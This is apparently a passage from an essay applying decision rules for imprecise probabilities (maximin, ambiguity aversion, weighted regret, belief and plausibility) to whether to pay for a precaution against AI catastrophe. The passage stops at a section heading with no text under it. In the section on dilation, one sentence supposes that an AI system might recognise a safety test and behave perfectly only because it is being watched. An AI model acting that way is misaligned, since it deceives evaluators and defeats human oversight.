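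With two options like these, minimax regret favours the precaution at any cost below 10.06 units, just as if p were the midpoint of the range. Elga objects to using the midpoint because it would be odd for evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 10.06% to support paying up to exactly 10.06 units and no more.

### Why the baseline can reverse the verdict

Maximin favoured the precaution when we compared how well the world would go. A cautious donor or official might instead ask how much good the precaution itself would do. Doing nothing is then the baseline, so it scores zero at every p. The precaution's gain over that baseline ranges from −0.88 to 19. Its worst score is below zero, so maximin now favours doing nothing.

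The beliefs, the options and the rule haven't changed, but the worst case has. If we look at how the world goes, the worst case for both options is p = 20%, which is where the precaution is most useful. If we look at gains, the worst case for the precaution is p = 0.12%, where it is mostly a waste of money. The expected loss of 200 units from doing nothing has dropped out of the comparison, because we subtracted it before looking for the worst case:

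lowest Eₚ(precaution) − lowest Eₚ(nothing) = −181 − (−200) = 19

lowest [Eₚ(precaution) − Eₚ(nothing)] = −0.88

Someone with a single probability would get the same answer whichever baseline they used. Maximality and minimax regret don't depend on the baseline either, because they compare the options at the same probability.

The reversal also occurs only if a person is very pessimistic. Under the Hurwicz rule, a person who looks at gains takes the precaution unless α is above about 95.6%, while a person who looks at the state of the world takes it unless α is below 4.4%. Anyone whose α is between those values takes the precaution whichever baseline they use.

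Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that aversion to ambiguity about one's own impact doesn't fit with simply wanting the world to go well. In their example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball from each. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and Bussaba bets on black while Rochana bets on red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives. Suppose a win on the unknown urn saves the equivalent of 10.5. If both women dislike ambiguity about how many lives they personally save, both may choose the known urn. Exactly one of them will then win, saving 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and the benefit would certainly have been 10.5.

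The precaution similarly makes the donor's own impact ambiguous but the future of the world slightly less so. Without the precaution, the expected loss could be anything from 1.2 to 200 units, and taking it narrows that spread from 198.8 to 178.9. Someone who dislikes not knowing how badly things might go therefore has a reason to take the precaution.

Another problem is that the answer depends on what counts as doing nothing. *Better difference-making views*, a forum post, argues that views of this kind give special status to a default option and can lead to general inaction, because almost anything a person does might backfire. Suppose a government is thinking of repealing a law that already requires the precaution. The gain from repeal is 1 − 100p, which runs from 0.88 down to −19, so maximin applied to gains now favours keeping the precaution. Two governments with the same beliefs and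 aims would make opposite choices because only one of them had inherited the law.

People may have other reasons to care about their own impact. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people want their lives to be meaningful, and an official accountable for public money may reasonably worry about wasting it. But that worry is about the official's responsibilities and doesn't make the danger any smaller.

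### What a straddling range permits

When a range includes values on both sides of the action threshold, maximality and E-admissibility allow a person to do nothing, but they don't require it or imply that the risk is small. Someone who says "p is probably below 1%, but nobody knows" has added to the range of 0.12% to 20% a judgement about which part of it is more plausible, and they need to defend that judgement.

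A person may also be free to decline this precaution but required to take a different one. For a precaution this effective, maximality permits either choice if it costs between 0.12 and 20 units, requires it if it costs less, and forbids it if it costs more. A small safety test that costs 0.01 units and removes a hundredth of the risk, for example, has a gain of 10p − 0.01, which is positive throughout the range, from 0.002 units to 1.99. Once the test is available, doing nothing is no longer permissible, even though no committee member's credence about AI has changed.

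If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the rules hardly disagree. Suppose p is between 2% and 20%. The precaution then gains between 1 and 19 units, so all the rules in the table favour it, and so does maximin applied to gains. If p is between 0.01% and 0.5%, the precaution loses between 0.5 and 0.99 units, and all of these rules favour doing nothing.

The precaution is better at every value of p between 2% and 20%, but this is easy to miss when comparing the options' ranges of expected value instead of comparing the options at each p. The expected value runs from −181 to −19 with the precaution and from −200 to −20 without it. These ranges overlap almost completely, which makes the choice look unclear. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* includes a rule called interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its best expected value is below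 another's worst. That rule would permit inaction here.

Whether someone should take the precaution can therefore depend on which credences belong in the range. Someone whose range comes from the expert panel's medians for 2100, which run from 2% to 10%, should take it. If they also include the 2023 sceptics' 0.12%, they may decline it. Joyce says the committee should contain the credences that the evidence does not exclude, but there is no accepted method for deciding which those are.

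The philosopher Roger White suggests that a credence should cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. Mogensen reports a counterexample from Joyce. Someone picks a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. The chosen coin could have any bias, but the right credence that it lands on a given side is exactly 50%. So someone who wants the range to straddle the threshold has to argue that a credence below 1% is a reasonable response to the evidence, not just that the evidence fails to rule out a chance of one in a thousand.

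Making the range as wide as possible doesn't avoid this problem either. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. The finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, so a range from 0.12% to 20% becomes a range from 1.2% to 71%. The new range is wider, but it lies entirely above the 1% threshold, so the person should now take the precaution. Bringing the whole range below the threshold would take a finding about 25 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. But someone who starts with a range from 0% to 100%, because they literally think the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything, will still have that range after either finding, and after any others like them. Philosophers call this inability to learn from evidence belief inertia.

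### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against ranges uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers A and then, moments later, B. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose credence in rain runs from 10% to 80% has no clear preference between taking and refusing either bet, since A is a good bet only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and B only if it is above 40%. Maximality permits them to refuse A and then refuse B. Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both, because that means turning down a certain $5.

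The same thing could happen in AI policy. Suppose a government already has a safety rule that costs 2 units and lowers the risk by a tenth of p. Someone proposes replacing it with the precaution from the worked example, which lowers the risk by the same amount but costs 1 unit. Adopting the precaution gains 100p − 1, and repealing the old rule gains 2 − 100p. Together they gain 1 unit, whatever p is. But if the government considers the two changes separately, each might do harm, so maximality permits it to reject both.

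Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is that refusing Bet A commits a person to thinking that the chance of rain is at least 60%, so they will accept Bet B. But then people would have to change their minds about the weather because they had refused a bet. Another is that a person who refuses Bet A must plan to accept Bet B and stick to the plan. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When someone offers her Bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same whether or not she has refused Bet A, so Elga sees no reason why the refusal should matter.

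Elga originally claimed that no acceptable rule could avoid the problem, but concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) that maximin avoids it. A person who follows maximin and thinks ahead will accept Bet A, because they know they will then accept Bet B and be sure of the $5. But maximin has the strange consequence that people must sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant.

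Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also defend rules that merely permit a person to refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. Still, the two bets at least show that someone with a range should consider related decisions together. A government that keeps the more expensive safety rule has made a mistake, even if it could justify each of its two votes.

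People who want to neglect AI risk gain little if Elga is right. They would need an exact credence, and it would have to be below 1% for them to decline the precaution in the example. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit more than one exact credence, so one reasonable person might say 0.5% and another 10%. The person who says 0.5% could decline the precaution, but only by committing to the claim that the risk is low.

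### Money pumps

A related objection is that people who can't compare two options might make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Suppose a country has the precaution at a cost of 1 unit. It abolishes the precaution, which is permissible because the range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold. Later it adopts the same precaution from a new supplier for 1.5 units. This is also permissible, since the gain of 100p − 1.5 ranges from −1.38 to 18.5. The country now has the same precaution as before but pays half a unit more for it. Philosophers call this a money pump because someone who collected the difference each time could keep repeating the cycle.

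This is a weakness, but a milder one than the usual money pump. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will want to make every trade. The country with a range is free to refuse at either step, and it can avoid the loss by refusing to buy back anything it once had for less. Elga would ask why its history should matter if it cares only about what happens next. Defenders of ranges have no very satisfying answer, except that someone who doesn't know which of two options is better may need something besides their beliefs to keep their choices consistent.

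### When learning widens the range

In some cases new evidence turns an exact credence into a range, which philosophers call dilation. To adapt White's example to AI, suppose a friend knows whether the statement "AI will cause a catastrophe" is true. On the heads side of a fair coin she writes whichever is true, the statement or its denial, and she writes the false one on the tails side. She then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. Before seeing the result, everyone should have a credence of 50% that it landed heads. If the coin shows "AI will cause a catastrophe", it landed heads only if that statement is true, so someone whose p runs from 0.12% to 20% now has the same range of credence in heads. If the coin shows the denial, their credence in heads runs from 80% to 99.88%.

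The example is stranger for a person who knows nothing about the statement. Their credence in heads goes from exactly 50% to a range from 0% to 100%, whichever side they see. If they know in advance that this will happen, it is hard to see why they should start at 50%.

The standard reply is that each committee member updates correctly, and would have moved in the opposite direction after seeing the other side of the coin. The two ranges look the same only because a range doesn't show which member holds which credence. That explains how dilation happens, but free information can still leave people less able to decide. AI research may produce such evidence. If a system behaves perfectly in a safety test, people who trust the test will be reassured, while people who suspect the system recognised the test may become more worried.

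### Do ranges throw away information?

Forecasters tend to object, more practically, that someone who reports a range may be discarding knowledge. Skilled forecasters' estimates become less accurate when researchers round them into a few broad categories, so the difference between 5% and 8% can be informative even when the forecaster can't explain it. Losing that information would lead to worse results over many decisions.

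This is a good reason to give exact numbers for elections and wars, where forecasters soon find out how well they did. It is a weaker reason to give them for AI catastrophe, because nobody has been able to check whether anyone's exact numbers there are worth having. The objection also assumes that people who give a range have rounded off an exact number, which isn't true of someone who looks at the evidence and can't choose between 3% and 15%.

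But most people who hold a range find some values in it more plausible than others. Someone may refuse to rule out either 0.12% or 20% and still find 3% much more believable than both. None of the rules in the table takes this into account, because their results depend only on which values are in the range.

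## Can some probabilities in the range count for more than others?

Suppose ninety-nine members of the committee in someone's head put p between 2% and 10%, and one puts it at 0.5%. The precaution from the worked example gains between 1 and 9 units on the majority's figures and loses half a unit on the dissenter's. Maximality rules out doing nothing only if the precaution is better on every member's figure, so here it permits doing nothing. Without the dissenter, the precaution would be compulsory, although the person's beliefs would hardly have changed.

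A plain range has this problem because a credence is either in it or out of it, and all the credences in it count equally. Several economists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to give better-supported credences more influence without returning to a single probability. Their proposals differ on whether thin evidence for a danger is a reason to worry about it less.

### Disliking ambiguity

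Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe a person who gives each probability function in the range a weight, μ, but doesn't simply average. The person works out an option's expected value under each function, puts each result through a second function, φ, and only then takes the weighted average:

V(f) = sum over p of μ(p) × φ(Eₚ(f))

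If φ is a straight line, this gives the same choices as averaging the probabilities first. If φ is concave, so that each further unit of expected loss counts more than the one before, the person is ambiguity averse. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and gets a different number from each. The manager may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but this is a much softer judgement than a 20% chance in a lottery, so the manager may want to be more careful with it.

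Now suppose someone gives the sceptics' 0.12% a weight of 98% and the concerned group's 20% a weight of 2%. Plain averaging tells them to refuse the precaution:

0.98 × (−0.88) + 0.02 × 19 = −0.48

An ambiguity-averse person with the function φ(x) = −exp(−0.02x) reaches the opposite decision:

| | Doing nothing | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if p = 0.12% | −1.2 | −2.08 |
| Expected value if p = 20% | −200 | −181 |
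| φ of the value at 0.12% | −1.024 | −1.042 |
| φ of the value at 20% | −54.60 | −37.34 |
| Average, weighted 98% and 2% | −2.096 | −1.768 |

The precaution's score is higher, so this person takes it. They would refuse it if they knew that p was exactly 0.52%, the weighted average of the two figures, so their doubt about p makes the precaution worth taking. They would still take it if they gave the concerned group's figure a weight of only about 0.1%, whereas someone who averages the two figures would need to give it a weight of 4.4%.

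The number 0.02 measures how much this person dislikes ambiguity, and it is fairly high. If the expected loss were equally likely to be 0 or 100, they would consider that as bad as a known expected loss of 72. But a much milder aversion is enough to justify the precaution. With 2% of the weight on the concerned group's figure, the precaution is the better choice whenever the number is above about 0.0043. Someone at that level would consider the same 0-or-100 uncertainty as bad as a known expected loss of about 55, compared with the average of 50.

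In this model, caution about thin evidence makes the poorly understood danger count for more. People who say that AI risk deserves less weight because so little evidence supports the estimates often treat this as simple caution, which the model contradicts. As with the plain range, the precaution narrows the gap between the good case and the bad one, which is also why insurance appeals to cautious people.

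The result depends on what the person is cautious about. Suppose they put 5% of the weight on the concerned group's figure, which is enough for plain averaging to favour the precaution, but apply φ to the gain from the precaution instead of to how the world goes. That gain is either −0.88 or 19, while the gain from doing nothing is always zero. The precaution then scores −1.001 and doing nothing scores −1, so they narrowly refuse the precaution. Maximin's verdict reversed in the same way when applied to gains.

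The smooth model usefully separates what people believe from how they feel about not knowing. Two people who follow maximin might use different ranges because they have different information or because one is more fearful, and we can't tell which from the ranges alone. The smooth model represents beliefs with μ and attitude with φ. Maximin is the extreme case in which aversion to ambiguity is infinite.

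It is less clear that anyone should be ambiguity averse. Klibanoff and colleagues concede that this is debatable, and defend only the weaker claim that many people would stand by such choices after thinking them over. The person in the table gives up an average of 0.48 units, by their own weights, to take the precaution, and someone who made thousands of unrelated decisions this way would expect to end up worse off. That argument is weaker for a single decision about a catastrophe, because there is no long run over which the losses and gains could even out.

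Economists have also debated whether the model separates belief from attitude. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* responds to thought experiments by Epstein and argues that they pose no difficulty for the model. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later gave the model a new foundation and studied the case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That case fits an investor with decades of price data better than it fits AI catastrophe, since nobody can repeat this century many times to see how often catastrophe occurs.

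### More at stake, more confidence needed

The smooth model still needs exact weights. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at the business school HEC Paris, has developed an approach that needs only a ranking of beliefs by how sure someone is of them.

Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, asks us to imagine a doctor with two patients, each of whom has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The tests all agree for one patient but conflict for the other. Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient, even though the best guess is the same for both. His general rule is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role in the decision.

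To apply the rule, Hill replaces the single set of probabilities with a series of sets, each inside the next. Larger sets support fewer beliefs, because more members have to agree, but the person holds those beliefs with more confidence. Hill compares this to a scientific community with a few leading scientists at the centre, all the full professors around them, and every active researcher around those. A claim that everyone accepts has more support than one that only the leading scientists agree on.

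Climate science already reports some findings in a similar way. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the 2021 international assessment of how much the planet warms in the long run when carbon dioxide doubles. The assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C. It calls warming above 1.5°C virtually certain, with high confidence, and warming below 5°C very likely, but with only medium confidence. Under Hill's rule, someone digging a drainage ditch could rely on the 5°C limit, but the designers of a city's sea wall might not be able to.

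Suppose someone has some confidence that p is between 2% and 5%, but high confidence only that it is between 0.12% and 20%. They use the narrow range when each unit in the worked example is worth a thousand dollars, and the wide range when each unit is worth a billion. What they should do also depends on the rule they combine with these ranges, because Hill's approach selects the range and leaves the rule open. The table shows the results for the original precaution and for one that costs 10 units:

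| Cost of the precaution | Stakes | Unanimity | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | take it | take it |
| 1 | high | either is permissible | take it |
| 10 | low | do nothing | do nothing |
| 10 | high | either is permissible | take it |

Under unanimity, higher stakes can only remove a preference. Someone who preferred the cheap precaution when little was at stake may decline it when more is. Under maximin, higher stakes make the person more pessimistic, so they take even the expensive precaution. When a high-stakes danger is known only with low confidence, unanimity therefore leaves the choice open, while maximin calls for more protection.

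Neither result means that we must ignore the risk. Hill says it may seem irresponsible to rely on hunches when many lives are at stake, if we can avoid it. Someone who does nothing about AI because they think p is probably below 1% is also relying on a hunch, which the rule doesn't allow at these stakes. They could insist on doing nothing only if they were highly confident that p is below 1%.

Hill (2016) compares making standards depend on stakes to statistics, where a weak test might justify a small bet but not a bet of millions on the same data. Someone who knows only that at least ten of the 100 balls in an urn are black might refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, but willingly pay 30 cents for a bet that pays $1. Hill shows that betting this way doesn't expose people to a series of bets that they are certain to lose overall.

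But the approach requires a rule for what counts as one decision. If a government considers a thousand small safety grants one at a time, the stakes are low each time, so it uses the narrow range and approves them all. If it votes on the whole programme at once, the stakes are high, so it uses the wide range, and under unanimity it may reject all the grants it would have approved separately.

### Weighted regret

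Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, also keep a set of probabilities, but attach a weight to each one. They object that an unweighted set has a sharp boundary between the probabilities it includes and the ones it leaves out, and that someone who uses one may fail to learn from evidence.

In the main example, a robot is delivering 1,000 cupcakes when it falls down some stairs. Either one cupcake has broken, which the customer will accept, or ten have, which the customer won't. Continuing the delivery gains 10,000 units in the first case and loses 10,000 in the second. Going back for a new batch scores zero in both cases. Opening the box to check before deciding gains 5,001 units in the first case and loses 4,999 in the second.

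If the two cases are equally likely, checking has the highest expected value, by one unit. If either case is 51% likely, checking is no longer best, so the choice depends on a difference in probability that nobody could justify. Minimax regret gives a more stable answer if regret is measured against the best option in the case that turns out to be true. Carrying on and going back could each fall short of that option by 10,000 units, and checking by only 4,999, so checking has the smallest maximum regret.

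Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake broke and about 35% if ten did. With a plain set, the report changes nothing, because one member still gives a probability of 1 to one broken cupcake and the other still gives a probability of 1 to ten. Halpern and Leung start both members with a weight of 1 and lower the second one's weight to 0.39, the ratio of the two chances. They multiply each member's expected regret by its weight and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. For carrying on, that figure is now about 3,900, which is lower than for checking, so carrying on is the better choice.

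In the worked example, someone who takes the precaution regrets the 1 unit it costs if it proves unnecessary or useless, while someone who does nothing regrets 999 units if the precaution would have prevented the catastrophe. If p is 20%, the precaution has a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, so the expected regret from doing nothing is about 20 units. If the sceptics' figure has a weight of 1, the precaution is the better choice once the concerned group's figure has a weight above 0.05. At a weight of 0.02, the person does nothing, as they would under plain averaging.

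A low weight reduces the influence of an alarming estimate, but the estimate can still justify a precaution if the stakes are high enough. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 5,000 units instead of 1,000, a weight of about 0.01 would be enough. New evidence can also raise the weight. If researchers found evidence that was ten times as likely if the concerned group were right as if the sceptics were, the weight would rise from 0.02 to about 0.2, and the person would take the original precaution.

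Halpern and Leung point out that this way of learning is appropriate only if the process producing the evidence stays the same. It works for repeated tosses of one coin, but not if someone swaps in a coin with a different bias each time. AI companies replace their systems every few months, so a run of safe behaviour from last year's models may be weak evidence about next year's.

Weighted regret can also ignore agreement. Suppose twenty different models of AI risk each put p near 20%, and each has a weight of 0.04, against 1 for the sceptics. Averaging combines the models' weights and strongly favours the precaution, with an expected gain of about 8 units. Weighted regret uses only the single worst case for each option, about 0.8 units for doing nothing and 1 unit for the precaution, so it favours doing nothing. Adding a third option can also change the ranking of the other two. If the robot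 could also take a gamble with twice the stakes of carrying on, the maximum regret would be 10,000 for carrying on and 14,999 for checking, so carrying on would then rank above checking even before the passer-by spoke.

### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes that experts on AI risk report how much they don't know separately from what they think. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), he illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The other three could show anything.

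Lohn defines Belief as the strength of the evidence for a claim. One face out of six definitely has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim. Two faces definitely have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance and would disappear if all six faces were visible.

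For AI, Lohn suggests asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there won't be one, and their ignorance. For the die, these numbers would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a catastrophe is the first number, and Plausibility is the first number plus the ignorance.

Experts can report the same probability but have very different assessments. Lohn shows that [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25%, because in each, the certainty in catastrophe (the first number) is a quarter of the total certainty (the sum of the first two). An expert with the first assessment claims to understand the situation fully, while an expert with the second has almost no evidence either way and considers a catastrophe almost completely plausible.

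An analyst can also adjust for an expert's reliability. If an expert's assessment is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the first two numbers shrink to 30% of their size and the rest becomes ignorance:

[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]

Distrusting the expert lowers the Belief in a catastrophe from 20% to 6%, but raises its Plausibility from 20% to 76%. Someone who divides an alarming estimate by ten because they don't trust its source makes only the first change, and so treats their doubts about the source as evidence of safety.

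Experts also contradict each other, which Lohn illustrates with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If Mustard and Plum are the only suspects and only one of them did it, the witnesses can't both be reliable. The chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, the chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%. Dempster's rule, the usual way to combine such evidence, discards the remaining 60%, which is the impossible case where both are reliable, and scales up the other chances to total 100%. Belief in Mustard's guilt is then 50%, and its Plausibility is 62.5%.

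The same calculation could combine the views of a concerned expert and a sceptic, but the result would depend heavily on the reliability assigned to each. If Miss Scarlett were 95% reliable instead of 75%, Belief in Mustard's guilt would fall from 50% to 17%. For AI, nobody has a good way to choose between those two figures, since no forecaster has a record of predicting comparable catastrophes. Scaling up the remaining cases also hides how badly the witnesses disagree.

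Even with Belief and Plausibility, a person needs a rule for choosing what to do when the probability is a range. On the assessment [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the precaution in the worked example would lose 0.9 units if p equalled the Belief and gain 98.7 if p equalled the Plausibility. Lohn also warns that when experts conflict, the two measures are not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

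Still, the method makes one kind of argument for ignoring the risk harder to defend. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a catastrophe. A politician could quote the Belief of 0.1% as though it meant that the risk was tiny, but the evidence against a catastrophe is only 0.3%, which is no basis for reassurance.

### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics, keeps the range as it is but argues that preferences based on it should come in degrees. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) describes his proposal, which shared second place in an August 2026 essay competition on cluelessness on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vinding objects that, under maximality, a clear preference becomes no preference at all when a single probability in the range doesn't support it. On his view, someone can strongly prefer an option even if not every probability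 in the range favors it.

The formula he offers as an example takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the gap between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the worked example, the precaution's expected value runs from −181 to −2.08, so the midpoint is −91.54 and the half-width is 89.46. For doing nothing, the range is −200 to −1.2, with a midpoint of −100.6 and a half-width of 99.4:

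(−91.54 + 100.6) / (89.46 + 99.4) = 9.06 / 188.86 = 0.05

On a scale where 1 is a full preference for the precaution and −1 a full preference for doing nothing, this is barely a preference. But we could instead begin with the difference between the options at each p, which runs from −0.88 to 19. That range has a midpoint of 9.06 and a half-width of 9.94:

9.06 / 9.94 = 0.91

This is close to a full preference, although the beliefs and the options are the same as in the first calculation. That calculation gives a low number because both options' ranges are very wide, and nearly all of that width comes from danger that the precaution can't remove. The second calculation compares the options at the same p, so the danger they share cancels out.

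The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, one of the competition's judges, took Vinding's objections to maximality seriously but wasn't sure how to understand the alternative. Under maximality, either we should prefer one option to another or we shouldn't, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for the answer to be partly yes. The two calculations illustrate his worry, because a government told to prefer the precaution to degree 0.05 or 0.91 still has to decide whether to adopt it. The degree might help it decide how much of a budget to commit, but then it matters a great deal which number is right.

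Jesse Clifton, another judge, objected that Vinding's formula violates independence, the principle that adding the same consequences to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. To see how this can happen, suppose a committee has three members, with p at 0.12%, 0.5% and 20%. The member at 0.5% also expects a loss of 300 units from pandemics that have nothing to do with AI, and the others expect none. If we leave the pandemics out, the formula gives 0.05 as before. The table shows what happens if we include them:

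| Member's p | Precaution | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | −2.08 | −1.2 |
| 0.5% | −305.5 | −305 |
| 20% | −181 | −200 |
| Midpoint of the range | −153.79 | −153.10 |

Doing nothing now comes out slightly ahead, although the precaution has no effect on pandemics. The member at 0.5% now sets the bottom of both ranges instead of the member at 20%, so the case in which the precaution does the most good no longer affects the result.

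Clifton said that if he developed the idea further, he would look towards the midpoint of the differences, which pandemics can't affect in this way. But that method can produce circular preferences. Suppose three committee members expect programme A to gain 1, 2 and −3 units, programme B to gain −2, 3 and −1, and programme C to gain nothing. A's advantage over B is 3, −1 and −2, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest is 0.5. B's advantage over C and C's advantage over A have the same midpoint. So someone who uses this method prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid this, but a person who acts on circular preferences risks becoming a money pump.

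Clifton's main concern was that the edges of the range may be too fuzzy for the formula to give any answer. With the bottom of the range at 0.12%, either version of the formula favours the precaution if the top is above 1.88% and doing nothing if it is lower. Someone who can't say whether the highest reasonable credence is 1.5% or 20% therefore can't say which option they prefer, even slightly.

The formula also gives no extra influence to the better-supported members, because it uses only the ends of the ranges. If p were below 0.9% in ninety-nine members and 20% in one, the graded preference for the precaution would be about as strong as if the members were spread evenly. The outlier can therefore outweigh all the other members, whereas under maximality it can only prevent a preference for doing nothing. Vinding's objection to the veto is a good one, but to meet it he would have to add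 information about how plausible each member is.

### Do weights bring back false precision?

Someone who can't choose between 3% and 15% as the value of p may also seem unable to justify giving the concerned group's figure a weight of 2% rather than 5%. If they give a range of weights instead, they face the question of whether some weights in that range should count for more than others, and so on without end.

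But a plain range has its own false precision. Someone whose range begins at 0.12% has admitted that credence and excluded 0.11%, and nobody's evidence can support such a sharp line. A fair test is therefore whether the decision depends on more precision than the person has. For the two figures in the worked example, these are the smallest shares of the total weight on 20% that favour the precaution:

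| Method | Share of the weight needed on 20% |
|---|---|
| Weighted regret | 4.8% |
| Plain averaging | 4.4% |
| Smooth model with mild ambiguity aversion (0.005) | 1.8% |
| Smooth model with strong ambiguity aversion (0.02) | 0.1% |

Someone who can say only that the share is between 6% and 30% has a very vague view, but every method in the table favours the precaution throughout that range. Someone who puts it between 1% and 3% should refuse the precaution under plain averaging or weighted regret and accept it under strong ambiguity aversion. The objection is decisive only for someone whose range includes the threshold for their method. For example, a person who averages and puts the share between 2% and 8% would still be undecided after adding weights.

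The table also shows that a person's attitude to ambiguity can matter more than their exact weights. The numbers 0.005 and 0.02 describe what someone is willing to accept, so they can't be falsely precise in the way an estimate of p can. But they can still be arbitrary, and few people could say which one describes them.

Hill's approach avoids numerical weights, since the person only has to say which beliefs they are surer of. But they also have to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. In the earlier example, that decision determined whether they had to take the cheap precaution.

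A stricter defender of ranges can reject weights. On this view, the evidence doesn't support any credence in the range more than another, so if 3% were better supported than 20%, 20% wouldn't be in the range. This view is consistent, but it makes neglecting AI risk harder to justify. Its defenders can't say that the high estimates are in the range but too speculative to count for much, because that gives them a low weight. They have to argue that the evidence rules out those estimates, or accept that they count as much as any others.

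## What if we cannot tell whether acting would help or harm?

Averages, ranges and weights are ways of handling doubt about p, but they all assume that the precaution lowers p, which may be wrong. A safeguard could make a company complacent, so that it releases a system it would otherwise have held back. Safety research could make AI more capable as well as safer.

Suppose the precaution in the worked example might do anything from cutting the probability of catastrophe by 10% to raising it by 5%. Let e be the fraction of the risk that it removes, with a negative e if it adds to the risk:

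net gain = 1,000 × p × e − 1

With p still between 0.12% and 20%, the gain from the precaution now ranges from −11 to +19 units, with both extremes at p = 20%. At p = 0.12%, the precaution loses about 1 unit whether it lowers or raises the risk, because there is so little risk to change.

| Rule | Precaution | Doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | better by up to 19 | better by up to 11 | either is permissible |
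| Maximin | −211 | −200 | do nothing |
| Hurwicz | −211α − 2.08(1 − α) | −200α − 1.2(1 − α) | do nothing, whatever α is |
| Minimax regret | 11 | 19 | take the precaution |

Maximin previously favoured the precaution because it made the worst case slightly less bad. Now the worst case is that p is 20% and the precaution raises it to 21%, so maximin favours leaving things alone. The Hurwicz rule also opposes the precaution, even for a complete optimist, because it depends only on each option's best and worst cases. The precaution does the most good when AI is very dangerous and the precaution works, which is neither the best case nor the worst.

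Minimax regret still favours acting, because the maximum regret is 11 units if we act and 19 if we do nothing. It would favour doing nothing if the precaution could raise the risk by more than 9%.

### Why doubt about the sign does more damage

Someone who knows that a precaution helps, but not how dangerous AI is, has several ways to decide whether to act. They can look for a precaution with downsides small enough to make it worth taking at every p in the range, argue that the stakes are higher, or learn more about p.

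None of this works when we can't tell whether the precaution would help or harm. If the precaution were free, its gain would still range from −10 to +20. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 100,000 units, the gain would range from −1,001 to +1,999, so the possible harm would grow along with the possible benefit. Learning that p was exactly 20% would leave the range unchanged at −11 to +19. The usual argument that a huge danger justifies a small expense assumes that the expense is the most we can lose.

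But the possibility of harm alone doesn't rule out acting. Suppose the risk, p, is 10.06%, the equal-weight average of the two groups' estimates, and the precaution either cuts it by 10% or raises it by 5%. Someone who maximises expected value should take the precaution if they think the chance of a cut is more than about 40%. Someone who won't give a number, but is sure that help is at least as likely as harm, should also take it, for an expected gain of at least 1.5 units. Uncertainty about whether the precaution helps or harms leaves the choice open only if reasonable estimates of the chance of a cut fall on both sides of that 40% threshold.

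Carl Shulman, who studies risks to humanity's survival, has objected that ranges like this are suspiciously convenient. He was responding to an example in which someone considering a safety job at an AI company puts the chance that the job would speed up AI development at between 40% and 60%. A range is centred on exactly 50% only if the evidence happens to balance. That's a fair challenge to the example, though a range from 45% to 65% would leave the choice just as open under maximality. Shulman also doubts that there are thousands of comparable considerations on each side, because people who claim this rarely list them.

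### Mogensen's two charities

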